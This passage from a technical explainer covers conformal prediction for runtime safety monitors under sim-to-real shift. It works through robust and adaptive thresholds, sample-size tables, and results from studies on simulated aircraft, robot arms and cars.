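Sometimes a developer has no labelled real runs. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) deals with a network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from images. Reliable labels exist only for synthetic images, and the network makes larger errors on real ones. A threshold set on synthetic images is therefore too small, but the predicted ranges still look plausible, so a developer can't detect the problem from the output. The developer of a taxiing monitor faces a similar problem because violations are plentiful only in the simulator.

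Robust conformal prediction keeps the simulated runs but uses a stricter threshold. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) apply it in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* to monitors that forecast whether a system will meet a requirement written in signal temporal logic.

The developer has to state how different simulated and real runs can be. One measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is 0.03, an event that happens in 2% of simulated runs happens in at most 5% of real runs.

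This is all the correction needs. To get an error rate of at most 5% in real operation at a distance of 0.03, the developer sets the threshold for a 2% error rate in simulation, which means calibrating at 98%. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, give the general formula. With K runs, an error rate δ and a distance ε, the margin is the score at the quantile

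(1 + 1/K)(1 − δ + ε)

This number can't exceed 1, so K must be at least (1 − δ + ε) / (δ − ε). For an error rate of 5%, that gives:

| Distance between simulated and real runs | Calibrate at | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 |
| 0.01 | 96% | 24 |
| 0.02 | 97% | 33 |
| 0.03 | 98% | 49 |
| 0.04 | 99% | 99 |
| 0.05 or more | – | No number is enough |

A simulator can produce 99 runs in a few hours, so the number of runs is rarely a problem. The harder requirement is that the distance between simulated and real runs stay below 0.05. At 0.05, 5% of real runs could be of a kind that never occurs in the simulator, and the monitor's errors on them could be arbitrarily large. The only threshold that still preserves the guarantee is one that makes the monitor always warn.

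The tolerable distance depends on how the developer defines the score. If each time step has its own margin, the allowed error must be divided among the steps. With a 5% allowed error, a 12-second horizon and one forecast per second, each step gets about 0.4%, so the method fails at any distance above about 0.004. Zhao and colleagues and Hashemi and colleagues both avoid this by using one score for the whole forecast, such as the largest error after rescaling each step.

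Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a simulated F-16 aircraft that had to stay above 60 feet. The calibration runs had slightly less noise than the test runs, and the distance between the two sets was 0.142. The target was 80% correct bounds, which the robust method reached and the ordinary one did not. In another test, a simulated robot arm moved a box past a human inspector. The test runs differed from the calibration runs only in that the box started 1 cm farther along each of two directions. The estimated distance between the scores was 0.051 in one version of the method and 0.076 in the others.

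These distances were acceptable because the error rate was 20%. At 5%, moving the box by even a centimetre would have been too much. Both "real" systems were also simulated, so the experiments show that the correction works when the distance is known, but not that it can correct for the difference between a simulation and a physical machine.

The distance between complete simulated and real runs also includes any difference in the mix of scenarios. The Berkeley team's taxiing program started 81% of its runs more than 1.5 m from the centreline. If real aircraft always started closer than that, the distance would be at least 0.81, even if X-Plane simulated the world perfectly. Developers should therefore sample scenarios for calibration runs at realistic frequencies, whatever mix they used for training.

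### How anyone would know the size of the gap

The guarantee depends on the distance that the developer chooses. Hashemi and colleagues call it a "user-specified" parameter, and Zhao and colleagues write that it can serve as a "tuning parameter in practice", as similar quantities do in robust control. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), which extends the approach to requirements about space as well as time, still assumes a known bound. If a developer picks 0.03 because it seems cautious, the guarantee depends on that guess, just as the PAC-Bayes bound for the drone monitor depended on the laboratory resembling the simulator.

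Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between the scores from their two simulated distributions. They took 800 runs from each distribution, computed the scores, fitted a smooth curve to each set and integrated half the absolute difference between the curves. Comparing scores is easier than comparing whole runs, and the distance between the scores is never larger than the distance between the runs.

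A developer with 800 real runs doesn't need simulated ones for calibration, since 19 real runs are enough for ordinary conformal prediction at a 5% error rate. The exception is calibrating a threshold for missed violations, which requires runs that contain violations. The relevant distance is then the one between simulated and real violations, which a developer can't measure from safe real runs.

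Small samples also make the gap look larger than it is. Suppose a developer takes two sets of 800 runs from the same distribution and sorts their scores into ten groups of equal probability. Chance alone would put the two sets about 0.06 apart on average. With 60 runs compared against a very large set, they would be about 0.15 apart. At an error rate of 5%, noise of 0.06 makes the estimate useless. Smooth curves reduce this noise but can also hide real differences.

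This may partly explain a result in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, which tried the robust method on two simulated cars with a target error rate of 10%. The estimated distances ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, which was too large for the method in every setting. Even when the test conditions matched the training conditions, the distances were 0.142 for one car and 0.159 for the other. The study concludes that nobody can safely assume a bound even for familiar conditions. Those two values could be partly due to chance, because the calibration set for the first car had only about 60 runs.

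The study ran the robust method anyway with smaller assumed distances, and the method's bounds held only 25% to 52% of the time. Bounds from ordinary conformal prediction held 64% to 92% of the time, which is puzzling because the robust margin should never be smaller than the ordinary one when both come from the same runs. These figures are therefore weak evidence about the robust method's accuracy, and the distance estimates are a stronger objection to the method.

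A simpler check doesn't require the distance. The developer sets the threshold in simulation, then records some ordinary real runs and counts how often the score exceeds the margin. If it never does in 59 runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the real error rate is below 5%. This check needs about three times as many runs as the 19 for conformal prediction, but its guarantee holds for this particular threshold and not just on average. It has the same blind spot for rare violations.

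### Adjusting the threshold during operation

The 2025 study on the two cars instead recommends adaptive conformal prediction, which needs no assumption about the gap. The monitor starts with a target error rate δ and a working rate δₜ, which sets the current margin. At every step, once the true outcome of an earlier forecast is known, it updates the working rate:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the forecast was too optimistic by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise. The number γ sets how fast the working rate adjusts. With the study's values of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the margin larger, and each correct bound raises the rate by 0.0005. Nine correct bounds cancel one miss, so the rate settles when one forecast in ten is a miss.

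Over T steps, the average miss rate can't exceed

δ + (δ + γ) / (Tγ)

whatever happens in the world. With the study's values, that is 10% plus 21/T. For a 200-second taxi run with one forecast per second, the limit is 20.5%. It takes 2,100 forecasts, or 35 minutes of taxiing, to bring it down to 11%.

A wide margin causes false alarms, so the study combined the adaptive threshold with retraining. The monitor saves the stretches of history on which its forecasts were far off, groups similar ones, and trains an extra forecaster for each group. In operation it uses whichever forecaster best fits the current situation. It keeps the old forecaster because a retrained one predicted corners better but straight sections worse.

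The table shows results for two unfamiliar conditions. In one, a small car drove down a hallway after losing five of its 21 laser readings. In the other, a race car that had trained with one other car on the track encountered up to five other cars.

| Threshold | Missing readings: recall | Missing readings: precision | More cars: recall | More cars: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain forecast | 48% | 100% | 82% | 71% |
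| Ordinary conformal | 56% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Adaptive | 56% | 92% | 97% | 54% |
| Adaptive, with retraining | 94% | 76% | 98% | 59% |

With more cars on the track, the adaptive threshold found more violations than the ordinary one but raised more false alarms, and retraining recovered a little of the lost precision. With missing readings, the adaptive threshold alone caught no more violations than the ordinary one, and almost all the improvement came from retraining. Using real data to improve the forecasts can therefore help more than using it only to adjust the threshold.

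Nobody has yet shown these results on a physical car, and the method's conditions are harder to meet outside simulation. The monitor needs the true outcome a few steps after each forecast. The study assumes error-free knowledge of the car's state, the map and every obstacle, while a real aircraft would have to check its forecasts against GPS positions that contain errors. If a warning stops the aircraft, the monitor also can't get the outcome it needs, because the aircraft's path while braking doesn't show where it would otherwise have gone.

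The guarantee covers the average over time, so misses can come in clusters. In a 200-second run, a 10% miss rate could mean 20 consecutive seconds of wrong forecasts. The aircraft in the earlier example took only 13 seconds to drift from the centreline past the limit, so the threshold would widen only after the violation.
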